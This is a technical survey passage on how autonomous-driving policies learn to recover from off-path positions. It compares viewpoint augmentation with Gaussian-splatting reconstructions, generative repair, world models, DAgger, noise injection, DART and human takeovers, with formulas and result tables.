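3D Gaussian splatting represents a scene as a large number of soft-edged blobs. Each blob has a position, a shape, an opacity and a colour that can depend on the viewing direction. To render a pixel, the program sorts the blobs along the line of sight from near to far and blends their colours:

$$I=\sum_{k=1}^{N} a_k\,c_k\prod_{j=1}^{k-1}(1-a_j).$$

Here $c_k$ is the colour of blob $k$ and $a_k$ is its opacity at this pixel, which falls towards the blob's edge. The product is the share of light that gets past the blobs in front. If three blobs have opacities of 0.5, 0.8 and 1 from front to back, they contribute 50%, 40% and 10% of the pixel's colour.

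The blobs come from an optimisation that runs separately for each recorded drive. The program renders the view from a recorded camera position, compares it with the recorded image $I^*$, and adjusts the blobs to reduce the difference. Yang, Pan and colleagues, in *Driving View Synthesis on Free-form Trajectories with Generative Prior*, use the loss

$$L=\lambda\,\lVert I-I^*\rVert_1+(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{SSIM}},$$

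where the first term compares individual pixels and the second compares local patterns. Moving vehicles have their own blobs, which travel with each vehicle's tracked outline. After the optimisation, their system renders 34 images per second.

### Why quality falls away from the recorded path

The loss compares images only where the camera went, which in most recordings is a single line down the street. Suppose the car ahead stays 20 m away. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a blob on its right tail light, 1 m to the side, appears 50 pixels right of the image centre. A blob twice as large, 40 m ahead and 2 m to the side, looks the same in every frame, so both give the same loss. If the camera then moves 1 m sideways, the correct blob shifts by 50 pixels and the wrong one by 25.

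*FreeSim* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows an example of such errors, in which objects in one reconstruction have a ghostly second outline after a shift of only 50 cm. Lidar removes much of the ambiguity by measuring distances directly, but its points are sparse and do not cover the whole scene.

Off-path renders are also hard to evaluate because there is no true image to compare them with. The usual substitute is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a set of rendered images with those of a set of real ones. A low FID means that the images look realistic as a group, but a realistic image can still have lane markings in the wrong place.

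Yang and colleagues therefore also ran a lane detector and a vehicle detector on their renders. They scored the lane detector by the intersection over union of detected and true lanes, and the vehicle detector by average precision; a perfect score on either measure is 1. The table compares Street Gaussians, which uses only the recorded images, with their method, DriveX (2025), which builds on Street Gaussians.

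| Sideways shift | Lanes, Street Gaussians | Lanes, DriveX | Vehicles, Street Gaussians | Vehicles, DriveX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.267 | 0.288 | 0.592 | 0.593 |
| 2 m | 0.212 | 0.271 | 0.585 | 0.590 |
| 3 m | 0.172 | 0.270 | 0.570 | 0.571 |

Between 1 m and 3 m, the plain reconstruction's lane score fell by 36%, while its vehicle score fell by only 4%. Lane markings are thin and close to the camera, so small position errors probably damage them more. This is a problem for viewpoint augmentation, because a policy needs lane markings most when getting back on course. DriveX's lane score fell by only 6% over the same distance.

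### Real images as targets for off-path repair

DriveX gets its extra information from a video diffusion model, a network trained on large amounts of video to produce plausible footage. After an initial reconstruction, DriveX renders a video in which the camera moves sideways off the recorded path. It also warps the nearest recorded image to match each new camera position and marks the regions where the warped and rendered images differ. The diffusion model repaints mainly those regions, and DriveX then fits the blobs to the repaired video as well as the original recording.

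A better reconstruction gives the diffusion model a better starting point, so Yang and colleagues repeat the repair every 3,000 steps. In one comparison, repeating the repair instead of doing it once improved the FID from 89.1 to 74.3. Training took 1.6 times as long with the repeated repairs.

Training a repair network requires pairs of damaged and clean images, and there are no clean images off the path, so Fan and colleagues created the damage on the path. They reconstructed 20-frame pieces of a drive and held back the last few frames of each. Renders of the held-back frames have errors similar to those in off-path renders, but they can be paired with real images. The errors are most similar for side-facing cameras, which move sideways relative to their own view as the car drives forward. With random errors added, this method produced about 1.5 million pairs. They then extended the reconstruction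 outwards by 50 cm at a time, repairing the new views at each step, so the network never had to repair a badly damaged image.

*ReconDreamer* (2024) also uses a repair network to improve a reconstruction. According to *ReconDreamer#* (2026), *ReconDreamer* gets its damaged images by stopping the reconstruction early, when renders along the recorded path are still blurred and ghosted.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCamDriving*, object that such networks learn to repair only the kinds of damage they were trained on, while off-path damage varies from scene to scene. They instead train a network to turn a damaged video, rendered from up to 4 m to one side, into the clean recording. In use, the network receives the clean recording and generates the shifted video. Reconstructing about 1,600 scenes to create more than 110,000 training pairs took 8,240 GPU hours, or roughly five per scene.

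Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *VisionNVS*, avoid reconstruction and turn the task into inpainting. Their program estimates the depth of a recorded image and calculates which pixels would disappear if the camera moved, for instance, 1 m sideways. It discards the shifted image, which contains depth errors, and keeps only the mask $M$ of lost pixels. It then cuts those pixels out of the original image and fills the holes with material from neighbouring cameras:

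$$I_{\text{input}}=I_{\text{recorded}}\odot(1-M)+I_{\text{neighbour}}\odot M,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The network learns to turn this patchwork back into the recorded image. Its target is therefore always a real photograph. In a comparison at a 1 m shift, training on warped images gave an FID of 21.8. Real targets reduced this to 14.3, and the material from neighbouring cameras to 12.0.

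The next table gives FID by distance for these two methods and for plain reconstructions in the same tests. Lu and colleagues used nuScenes, and the ReCamDriving results come from the Waymo Open Dataset.

| Sideways shift | Reconstruction (OmniRe), nuScenes | VisionNVS, nuScenes | Reconstruction (DriveStudio), Waymo | ReCamDriving, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 31.5 | 12.0 | 83.3 | 13.8 |
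| 2 m | 43.3 | 12.5 | 104.2 | 25.0 |
| 3 m | – | – | 116.1 | 28.4 |
| 4 m | 67.4 | 16.1 | 144.1 | 32.4 |

Scores from the two datasets are not comparable. FreeVS, an older method included in both tests, had an FID of 51 at 1 m in one and 63 in the other. Within each test, the plain reconstruction deteriorates quickly and the generative method much more slowly. But FID favours methods that generate realistic images, and neither Lu and colleagues nor Li and colleagues trained a driving policy on the resulting images.

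Commercial tools have similar limits. NVIDIA's *Generate Novel Views with NuRec*, a guide to the company's reconstruction software, gives 1 to 4 m as typical for a lane shift and warns that very large shifts degrade the images. This range is about the same as that of comma.ai's reprojection.

### Testing recovery from rendered positions

Whether imperfect renders matter depends on how a policy responds to them. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence, because it uses such images to test recovery. This test is the basis of the NAVSIM-v2 benchmark.

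The policy first plans a 4-second path from a real recorded frame. A simple simulator runs the path, scores it for collisions, lane keeping, progress and comfort, and records the car's final position. The policy then plans again from several positions around where the human driver was after 4 seconds. These positions are 50 cm apart sideways, up to 2 m on either side, and 5 m apart lengthwise. 3D Gaussian splatting renders the images for them before the test begins.

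The final score gives more weight to positions near the endpoint of the policy's own first plan. If $\hat x$ is that endpoint, $x_i$ the starting position of the $i$-th second plan and $s_i$ its score, then

$$\text{score}=s_{\text{first}}\cdot\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i-\hat x\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad \sigma^2=0.1.$$

If the first plan ends exactly on one of the prepared positions, with others 50 cm to either side, that position gets about 63% of the weight and its two neighbours get about 18% each. A policy that drifts left is therefore tested mainly on how well it recovers from the left.

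This takes about 13 plans per scene, while the 8-second closed-loop simulation that Cao and colleagues compared it with takes 80. Across 83 planners, the two-stage score explained 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, while a single stage explained 70%. These planners received true positions and maps instead of images, so the comparison supports the choice of starting positions and weights but does not test the rendered images.

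Cao and colleagues did test them in a separate experiment. They compared three kinds of input to LTF, a camera-only version of TransFuser that had been trained only on real images. The middle column of the table shows how accurately LTF mapped roads, walkways and vehicles.

| Input | Mapping accuracy | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| Real images, recorded positions | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Rendered images, recorded positions | 37.6 | 61.0 |
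| Rendered images, altered positions | 36.9 | 44.2 |

Replacing photographs with renders made LTF's maps worse but hardly affected its planning. Moving the car off the path made LTF plan much worse, although it could apparently still perceive the road about as well as before. The comma.ai results with a frozen encoder were consistent with this.

Some of the 17-point drop occurs because the altered positions are harder to drive from. PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner that receives true positions, stayed on drivable ground in 98.8% of cases from the recorded positions and 90.6% from the altered ones. LTF's rate fell by a similar amount, from 79.5% to 70.2%. LTF's lane-keeping subscore fell much further, from 94 to 45, but part of that fall may also be unavoidable, because a car that starts 2 m off-centre needs time to return.

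### Simple graphics instead of photographs

If policies tolerate imperfect renders, training images may not need to look real. *RAP* tests this idea by drawing roads as lines and areas, vehicles as coloured boxes, and traffic lights as small upright boxes in the signal's current colour. Everything fades into a black background with distance. The renderer needs only a drive's annotations, so it could draw scenes from all 1,200 hours of the nuPlan dataset, although only about 120 hours have camera images.

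The full training set contains about 565,000 samples. Most show ordinary driving, including 200,000 from the positions of other vehicles. Only 8,500 show the car on a path with the sideways and lengthwise offsets and noise described earlier.

The network must also handle real photographs, which look nothing like these drawings. *RAP* therefore trains it on 85,000 photographs paired with drawings of the same scene. Write $F^r_j$ for the features of the photograph at image location $j$ and $F^s_j$ for those of the drawing. The first alignment loss is

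$$L_{\text{spatial}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big\lVert F^r_j-F^s_j\big\rVert^2 .$$

Training holds the drawing's features fixed and moves the photograph's features towards them. A second loss uses a classifier that is trained to distinguish real images from drawn ones by their features, while the rest of the network learns to produce features that the classifier can't separate. The largest model's image encoder is a frozen general-purpose network, so these losses change only a small network on top of it.

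Moving the drawings' features towards those of the photographs, rather than the reverse, raised the average error of the predicted path from 1.02 to 1.12. Simpler drawings also worked better. In another comparison, replacing the black background with a sky and ground raised the error from 0.91 to 1.33.

Drawings leave out anything nobody annotated, such as a "Keep Left" sign in one of the test scenes. The trained network planned the wrong path when given only the drawing, but the right one when given the photograph. Aligning the features had apparently not removed the information about the sign, probably because the network also had to plan from real images during training.

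In its most relevant experiment, *RAP* compares training on 85,000 real samples with training on the same samples plus the 8,500 off-path drawings. On the first version of NAVSIM, which tests only recorded positions, both networks scored 92.5. On NAVSIM-v2, adding the drawings raised the score from 32.5 to 36.9. If the gain came only from having more data, we would expect some improvement on the first benchmark too. However, *RAP* reports only one result per training set on each benchmark, so we do not know how much of the gain is due to chance.

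The closed-loop evidence is weaker. On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes, a small version of *RAP* successfully completed 37.3% of routes. iPad, the planner that RAP takes much of its design from, completed 35.9%, which is three fewer routes.

Planners trained on photorealistic data have since scored higher. In a leaderboard snapshot from March 2026, Cao and colleagues list *RAP* at 39.6, Tian and colleagues' SimScale at 53.2 and the best camera-based planner, DrivoR, at 54.5. PDM-Closed scores 56.6. SimScale trains on reconstructed scenes with the car moved up to 2 m sideways, the same range as in the test. Its result shows that policies can learn to plan from such positions, but is weaker evidence about larger errors or real images. The planners also differ in many other ways, so the ranking does not isolate the effect of training on photorealistic images instead of drawings.

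### Practice inside a learned world model

From a single off-path image, a policy can learn what to do next from one position. To learn from a sequence of its own actions, it needs a simulator that responds to each one. The comma.ai system has two such simulators, and the newer one is a world model that generates every frame.

To generate each new image, the world model receives the last 2 seconds of images and car positions, along with the car's next position. It turns random noise into the image in 15 steps. The main version has 500 million parameters and learned from 400,000 one-minute clips, or about 6,700 hours of driving, at five frames per second and a resolution of 128 × 256 pixels. The model receives positions instead of steering commands, so researchers can change how the simulated car responds to steering without retraining it.

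Each generated frame becomes part of the input for the next, so small image errors can accumulate as steering errors do. Goff and colleagues reduced this problem by adding noise to the past frames in 30% of the training samples to teach the model to continue from imperfect images. They describe this step as essential. It is much the same remedy as viewpoint augmentation, applied to the simulator instead of the policy.

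The model also receives one second of the real recording from further ahead, up to about 9 seconds into the drive, which makes it possible to label off-path states. A second output of the network, the plan model, learns from human recordings to predict the path that connects the past to this known future. If the policy steers the car to the left during practice, the future segment still shows it back on the human driver's path, so the predicted path leads back there. Goff and colleagues call this recovery pressure, and found that without the future segment, the plan model did not steer back from a bad position.

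The policy never receives the future segment. Many copies of the policy drive in parallel, and at every step the system stores the image, the policy's action and the action the plan model would have taken. A central program trains the policy to predict the plan model's action from the images that led up to it. Training uses no reward, so it is still imitation, but on states the policy reached itself. The encoder stays frozen.

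In the MetaDrive tests described earlier, training in the world model worked about as well as training with reprojection. Over about two months, 500 openpilot users also drove with the two policies on real roads. They engaged the system for 52% of the distance they drove with the world-model policy and 48% of the distance with the reprojection policy. Both policies were usable, but the gap may not reflect a difference in quality, because drivers choose when to engage the system and may have driven different roads with each policy.

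Goff and colleagues forced the simulated car to drift 50 cm to one side over 25 steps, or 5 seconds, and used another network to estimate the car's position from the generated images. On average over 1,500 drives, the images showed a smaller drift than the commanded one. This is probably because the world model also learned from human recordings, which contain few views from 50 cm off-centre. The network that measured the drift may have had the same gap in its training data and underestimated the offset.

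An error of this kind can affect the labels. If the images show a drift of 40 cm but the car's recorded position is 50 cm off, and the plan model corrects for 50 cm, the policy learns to steer about 25% too strongly. This error is modest for lane keeping, and the policy passed its tests in a separate simulator.

The future segment also influences the rest of the scene. In one example, the generated traffic light turns green to match the recorded future. This would be a problem for teaching a policy when to stop.

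### Reinforcement learning in reconstructed streets

Reinforcement learning involves too much trial and error to be done on public roads, so it usually takes place in simulators such as CARLA. In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) moved this training into streets reconstructed from real recordings. They chose clips with dense, risky traffic and built a separate 3D Gaussian splatting model of each one.

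Training has three stages. First, one part of the network learns to produce a top-down map of lanes and other road users. Second, a separate image encoder and the planning part learn to imitate human drivers. Third, the policy drives in the reconstructed streets, and training alternates between reinforcement learning and imitation. Imitation keeps the driving smooth and human-like. The mapping part stays frozen after the first stage, so any errors it makes on off-path views will persist, but the image encoder keeps learning and may compensate for them.

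The policy receives a negative reward for hitting a moving object, hitting a fixed one, straying too far from the human driver's path or pointing too far away from the path's direction. Collisions with moving objects affect only the choice of speed, and the other three rewards affect only steering. Each negative reward also counts against earlier actions, with a weight that shrinks at every step back in time. If the weight shrinks by 5% per step and the policy acts every half second, an action 4 seconds before a crash still has 66% of the weight of the last action.

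Each of these four events also ends the attempt, because the reconstruction typically produces noisy images afterwards. The policy can therefore explore only near the recorded path, and how far it can stray depends on how well the reconstruction renders off-path views. Other road users replay their recorded movements, so this approach also has the problem of traffic that does not react.

Gao and colleagues report a collision rate three times lower than that of imitation-based methods in reconstructed streets not used in training. The policy was both trained and tested on rendered images, so part of the advantage may come from having trained on such images. The collision penalty also trains the choice of speed, which shifted views do not.

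### Learning from bad plans without rendering

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, cite reconstruction errors and the cost of building simulators as reasons to avoid closed-loop training. Their policy learns from plans that are close to the expert's but unsafe. For each recorded scene, they searched a library of 16,000 paths for those that stayed within 1 m of the expert's path on average but scored zero, for instance because they led to a collision. They then removed paths closer than 30 cm. About 86% of training samples had at least one such path.

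Training keeps the usual imitation loss and adds a penalty for predicting a path near a bad one. If $a$ is the average distance between the bad path and the expert's, and $d$ the distance between the bad path and the prediction, the penalty is proportional to

$$\max(0,\;0.9\,a-d).$$

For a bad path 80 cm from the expert's, the penalty applies when the prediction comes within 72 cm of the bad path. A prediction that matches the expert exactly is 80 cm away, so it has no penalty.

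The policy scored 40.4 on NAVSIM-v2, about 4% higher than the strongest comparable system that does not use a separate network or program to score its plans. It also scored 30.6 in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator built from reconstructed scenes, without having trained there. DriveWAM, a similar policy, scored 27.2. Because the policy's training images all come from the recorded path, the improvement on both tests suggests that some failures after a deviation come from poor planning in general, which a policy can partly correct without training on off-path views.

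## How does viewpoint augmentation compare with collecting off-path driving?

Viewpoint augmentation moves the camera while the recorded car stays on course. Engineers can instead let the car leave its course and record the driving. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) sorts the remedies for distribution shift into data augmentation, data diversification and on-policy learning. Data diversification can add noise to the expert's controls, while on-policy learning collects data as the learned agent drives.

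Data from a car that is actually off-centre has images without warping errors, a consistent history of frames, and speeds that fit the situation. But someone or something has to supply the right action for these states, and the car has to reach them safely.

### DAgger: labelling the states that the agent reaches

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is the standard on-policy form of imitation learning. Ross and colleagues give the following procedure:

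1. Record the expert's driving and train a first policy on it.
2. Let the current policy drive, and save every observation.
3. Have the expert label each saved observation with the action it would have taken there.
4. Add these pairs to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

In step 2, the expert may also take the controls at a randomly chosen share of the time steps. This keeps an early, poor policy from filling the dataset with useless states. In a test on Super Mario Bros., for example, the character often got stuck against an obstacle, so many saved frames showed the same spot. Halving the expert's share each round gave slightly better results in that test than withdrawing the expert after the first round.

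The guarantee rests on a simple comparison. Let $\pi_i$ be the policy that drives in round $i$, and $\epsilon_N$ the average error of the best single policy on the states from all $N$ rounds. Let $\gamma_N$, the regret, be the amount by which the policies' average error exceeds $\epsilon_N$ when each is tested on the states it reached itself. If the expert does not share the driving,

$$\min_i\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_{\pi_i}}\big[\ell(\pi_i(s),\pi^*(s))\big]\;\le\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_{\pi_i}}\big[\ell(\pi_i(s),\pi^*(s))\big]\;\le\;\epsilon_N+\gamma_N .$$

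The left-hand inequality holds because the lowest error among the policies cannot exceed their average, and the right-hand one follows from the definition of regret. For suitable losses, retraining on all the data makes $\gamma_N$ shrink roughly as $1/N$. After enough rounds, at least one policy therefore has an error close to $\epsilon_N$ on the states it visits, which behaviour cloning does not guarantee.

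With $u$ again the most that one error can cost if the expert takes over from the next step, the total cost of this policy satisfies

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon_N+O(1),$$

where $O(1)$ is a constant that does not grow with the length of the drive. The number of rounds required grows roughly as $uT$. In the lane example with $u=20$ and $T=100$, that would mean rounds in the thousands, though far fewer have been enough in practice.

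The bound improves on $T^2\epsilon$ only if the expert can recover quickly, as it can when the car is 50 cm off-centre. When the car is about to hit something, one wrong action can spoil the rest of the drive, so $u$ is of order $T$ and the bound is quadratic again. The error $\epsilon_N$ need not be small, for instance if the expert reacts to pedestrians that the camera cannot see. The proof also requires a strongly convex loss, which has a single, clearly defined minimum. A linear controller can meet this condition, but a deep network generally does not.

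Ross and colleagues tested a linear controller in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. The controller chose its steering five times a second from a 25 × 19 pixel image, and a person supplied the correct steering for each image. With ordinary imitation, more laps from the expert did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. Each round added about 1,000 images, so 15 rounds amounted to about 50 minutes of driving.

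### Who can label every frame?

In a simulator, a scripted expert can label a frame as soon as the agent reaches it by reading the car's true position and calculating the action. A crash only requires a restart. The expert must respond sensibly when the car is off the path, but lane-following programs usually do, since they steer towards a point on the route from wherever the car is.

When DAgger is used on a road, the policy steers while a person supplies the labels. The person would have to turn a wheel that has no effect on the car, so they couldn't feel whether a correction was strong enough. Labelling a video afterwards is no easier, because an hour at ten frames per second contains 36,000 frames. In *DART*, Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) list the tedium of labelling as one of DAgger's drawbacks, along with the danger of letting a poor policy control a physical machine and the computation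 needed for repeated retraining.

Several variants need fewer labels. *Sample Efficient Interactive End-to-End Deep Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2020) sorts situations into classes and adds new data only from classes in which the current policy is unsafe. A rule-based expert in the AirSim simulator supplies the labels automatically. EnsembleDAgger trains several networks and calls the expert when their outputs disagree. Xu and colleagues propose a more general score for choosing scenes, a weighted sum of the scene's risk, the model's uncertainty and the scene's distance from the existing training data. Off-path frames would score highly on distance.

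All these variants still need an expert who is available while the agent drives. Dong, Chung and colleagues (2026) rejected interactive methods for the stair-climbing robot in *ELLIPSE* because humans would have to annotate the correct waypoints, which they call costly and error-prone. They used viewpoint augmentation on lidar data instead. Their program merges neighbouring scans into a dense map of the staircase, picks a slightly different position for the robot and calculates what the lidar would measure from there. The label is the path of the original demonstration in coordinates relative to the new position. A filter removes moving objects from the map, so this approach suits a staircase better than a busy street.

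DAgger's advantage is largest for errors that a shifted camera cannot reproduce. If the agent brakes a second late for a queue, the recording of its drive shows the approach at excessive speed, and a scripted expert can label it with the harder braking required. The two methods also work together, as they did in Sharma and colleagues' experiments.

### Noise in the expert's controls

Noise injection collects off-path states during the expert's own drives. A program adds a disturbance to the steering command, the car drifts, and the expert brings it back. The correction is real expert driving, so it needs no separate labelling.

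*End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* combines this method with three cameras, because policies trained with the cameras alone were not robust enough. The two side cameras pointed 30° to the left and right, far more than a car yaws when it drifts within its lane. The finding is therefore weak evidence about augmentation with small shifts and rotations.

The disturbance is a triangular pulse, which imitates gradual drift better than a sudden jerk would. Codevilla and colleagues define it in their later CARLA work as

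$$s_{\text{perturb}}(t)=\sigma\gamma\,\max\!\left(0,\;1-\left|\frac{2(t-t_0)}{\tau}-1\right|\right),$$

where $t_0$ is the starting time, $\tau$ the duration, $\sigma$ a random sign and $\gamma$ the peak strength. They started a pulse with a probability of 10% every second, chose durations between 0.5 and 2 seconds, and set the peak to 0.15 on a scale where 1 is full lock.

Suppose full lock turns the wheels by 35°, the wheelbase is 2.7 m and the car travels at 8 m/s. If nobody corrects the steering, a one-second pulse leaves the car about 55 cm off its path and pointing nearly 8° away from it. A two-second pulse leaves it more than 2 m off the path and turned by almost 16°. These offsets and angles are well beyond those in most viewpoint augmentation.

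The car receives the expert's command plus the noise, but the training label must be the command alone, because a policy trained on the sum would learn to swerve for no visible reason. Even then, some labels are wrong. In an example from the 2017 experiments, the car drifted for about a second before the driver reacted, so images of the car leaving its course were labeled with commands that did not correct it.

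A policy that predicts a path needs more care because its label comes from the path the car took next. If a frame was recorded during the disturbance or just before it, that path includes the swerve, so engineers have to remove the frame or replace its label.

### What the noise achieved

In the 2017 experiments, a person drove in CARLA for two hours, with noise added for only about 12 minutes. The researchers also trained a one-fifth-scale truck by remote control in a residential area. The versions without noise apparently kept the side cameras.

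| Test | With noise | Without noise |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, training town: successful drives | 88% | 56% |
| CARLA, new town: successful drives | 64% | 22% |
| Truck: missed turns | 0% | 24.4% |
| Truck: interventions per run | 0.67 | 8.67 |

Each CARLA figure comes from 50 drives. The differences are about four standard errors in the training town and nearly five in the new one, so chance variation between drives does not explain them. Variation between training runs might explain part of the differences, because the table has one result per version. The truck results are averaged over three runs and show the same pattern.

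Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019) found an even larger effect in *Deep Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in Generic Urban Scenarios*. They disturbed a scripted expert in CARLA for one second in every eight and removed the frames recorded during the disturbance. The share of successful drives rose from 16% to 96% at an intersection and from 12% to 84% at a roundabout, again with 50 attempts each. In the training town, the average distance between lane departures rose from 0.3 to 6.9 km.

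The policy's input was a top-down map showing the true positions of lanes and vehicles, so the whole gain from the noise came from learning what to do at unfamiliar viewpoints, not from better perception there. In the training town, the car drove far better although its open-loop path error rose slightly, from 0.16 to 0.18 m.

### Limits in real traffic

Collisions in the CARLA tests were harmless because the driving was simulated. *Human Visual Attention Prediction Boosts Learning & Performance of Autonomous Driving Agents* (2019) describes a dataset of 7.3 hours of simulated driving. If the noise caused a collision, the researchers ended the episode and excluded that episode from the training data. On a public road, a pulse that moves the car more than 2 m could put it in front of oncoming traffic before the driver reacts.

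Higher speeds limit how strong the disturbances can be. At 20 m/s, the steering pulse from the example above would require a sideways acceleration of almost 14 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can provide. A weaker pulse is safer but produces smaller offsets, which ordinary driving data may already cover. Strong noise is also tiring for the driver. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* describes collecting the 12 minutes in simulation as "quite exhausting".

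Noise is still easy to add in simulators because a scripted driver does not get tired. *End-to-End Steering for Autonomous Vehicles via Conditional Imitation Co-Learning* (2024) again combines noise with three cameras, in 100 ten-minute episodes driven on autopilot.

### Matching the noise to the policy's errors

If the noise is much weaker than the policy's errors, the recorded corrections do not cover the states that the agent will reach. If it is much stronger, the expert spends time recovering from situations that the agent would never enter. DART, the method of Laskey and colleagues, sets the noise by measuring how much the current policy differs from the expert. For steering alone, its estimate of the noise variance is

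$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\big)^2\right],$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the current policy and the states $s_t$ come from the expert's drives with the noise of the previous round. The algorithm then scales this variance to the error it expects from the finished policy, records more drives with the new noise and retrains. If the policy's typical steering error is 1° and the engineers triple the variance, the expert drives with noise of about 1.7°.

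Laskey and colleagues prove that the policy's error on the expert's noisy drives differs from its error on its own drives by at most

$$T\sqrt{\tfrac12 D},$$

where each step's error lies between 0 and 1 and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two distributions of drives differ. Without noise, a scripted expert never produces the drives that follow from the policy's mistakes, so $D$ is infinite. Gaussian noise gives every possible command some probability and makes $D$ finite. That alone is not much of a guarantee, because once $D$ exceeds 2, the bound is larger than the greatest possible difference.

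DART and DAgger reached similar performance on four simulated bodies that learned to move forward. On the most complex body, a humanoid, DART needed a third of DAgger's computing time. DART's noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5% during data collection, whereas the policies that DAgger ran during training earned over 80% less than the expert. Noise of a fixed strength in all directions did poorly.

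Four people then used DART to teach a real robot arm to clear a path to a mustard bottle. The arm succeeded in 79% of attempts, compared with 49% after behaviour cloning with the same number of demonstrations. Doubling the noise variance lowered the success rate to 72%, perhaps because it made the demonstrations harder to give.

None of these tests involved driving, where the timing of the noise matters as well as its strength. At 10 m/s, a constant steering error of 1° turns the car by about 3.7° in a second. If the error has the same typical size but changes at random every tenth of a second, the car turns by only about 1.2°. A policy's errors probably persist, because successive images look alike. This favours the triangular pulses over the independent noise in DART.

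### Retraining the encoder on the agent's frames

The same idea works for perception. If an encoder has learned only from an autopilot's views, engineers can let the agent drive, save its frames, and retrain the encoder on the old and new frames together. This needs no expert because the perception labels come from the simulator's state.

Frames recorded while the agent drives contain off-centre views in the proportions the agent encounters, unlike the expert's recordings. They also cover problems unrelated to the camera's position. For example, Toromanoff and colleagues' agent stopped in front of sun reflections. Recording such an agent would add many frames of those reflections to the dataset, correctly labelled as road.

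However, the head has learned to interpret the old encoder's features, so it needs further training whenever the encoder is retrained. In reinforcement learning, this can take a lot of compute. It therefore makes sense to collect the agent's frames early and retrain the encoder once or twice before starting the long training run. The older frames are worth keeping in the dataset, because an improved agent visits the edge of the lane less often.

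The final encoder does not need viewpoint augmentation if a simulator can label every frame and the budget allows repeated collection and retraining. Augmentation still helps the first agent stay on the road long enough to collect useful frames. It is also simpler, because moving the camera around an autopilot supplies off-centre views in a single pass. On real roads, the agent's frames come without labels, so retraining requires human annotators or another network's estimates.

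### Learning from the policy's own drives and from takeovers

Recent systems often start with a policy trained by imitation and improve it on its own drives, or rollouts. In the supervised version of this method, a program or teacher labels the states in each rollout, and training continues with the usual imitation loss. This is essentially DAgger with a pretrained policy. Comma.ai trained its policy this way in a world model, with a planning network as the expert.

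Sampling several plans from a recorded frame is a poor substitute for letting the policy drive. When Zhang and colleagues had their policy generate eight paths for the same scene, the paths differed by only 2 cm on average, so a program that scores them has almost no difference to compare. Small differences lead to different situations only over time, and only if the policy's actions determine the next image.

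Zhang and colleagues also point out that scoring paths with a program makes the policy depend on handwritten rules or on a learned evaluator with its own biases.

Human takeovers provide feedback from real roads. A safety driver watches the policy drive and takes the wheel when something goes wrong, demonstrating how to recover from a state that the policy's own actions led to. TakeAD, which Zhang and colleagues cite, turns takeovers into preferences. Preference training generally uses pairs of paths for the same situation and makes the better path more probable relative to the worse one. In a takeover, the driver's path would naturally be the better one and the policy's plan the worse.

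Takeovers provide few corrections per hour of driving. Suppose a policy needs one takeover every 10 km, travels at 10 m/s and receives a 5-second correction each time. Collecting 12 minutes of corrections, as much noisy driving as the 2017 CARLA policy used, would take 144 takeovers and 40 hours on the road. This takes longer as the policy improves. Drivers also tend to wait until an error is obvious before taking over, so the frames in which the car began to drift have no corrected label. Viewpoint augmentation can supply examples of these small early errors without more driving.

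The table compares the methods in their usual forms.

| Method | States covered | Source of the label | Does other traffic react? | Real images? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint augmentation of recordings | Near the expert's path | Geometry and a chosen way back | No | Yes, with distortions | Creating the views |
| DAgger in a simulator | The agent's | Scripted expert | Yes | No | Repeated driving and retraining |
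| DAgger on a road | The agent's | Person, for every frame | Yes | Yes | Tedious labelling, dangerous driving |
| Noise injection | The expert's, after disturbances | The expert's corrections | Yes | Only on a road | Risk in traffic, strain on the driver |
| Retraining the encoder in a simulator | The agent's | Simulator, for perception only | Yes | No | Retraining the encoder and head |
| Rollouts in reconstructed scenes | The agent's, near the recorded path | Program, teacher or reward | Often not | Rendered from real recordings | Building the scenes |
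| Human takeovers | The agent's, after a clear error | Safety driver | Yes | Yes | Many hours of driving per correction |
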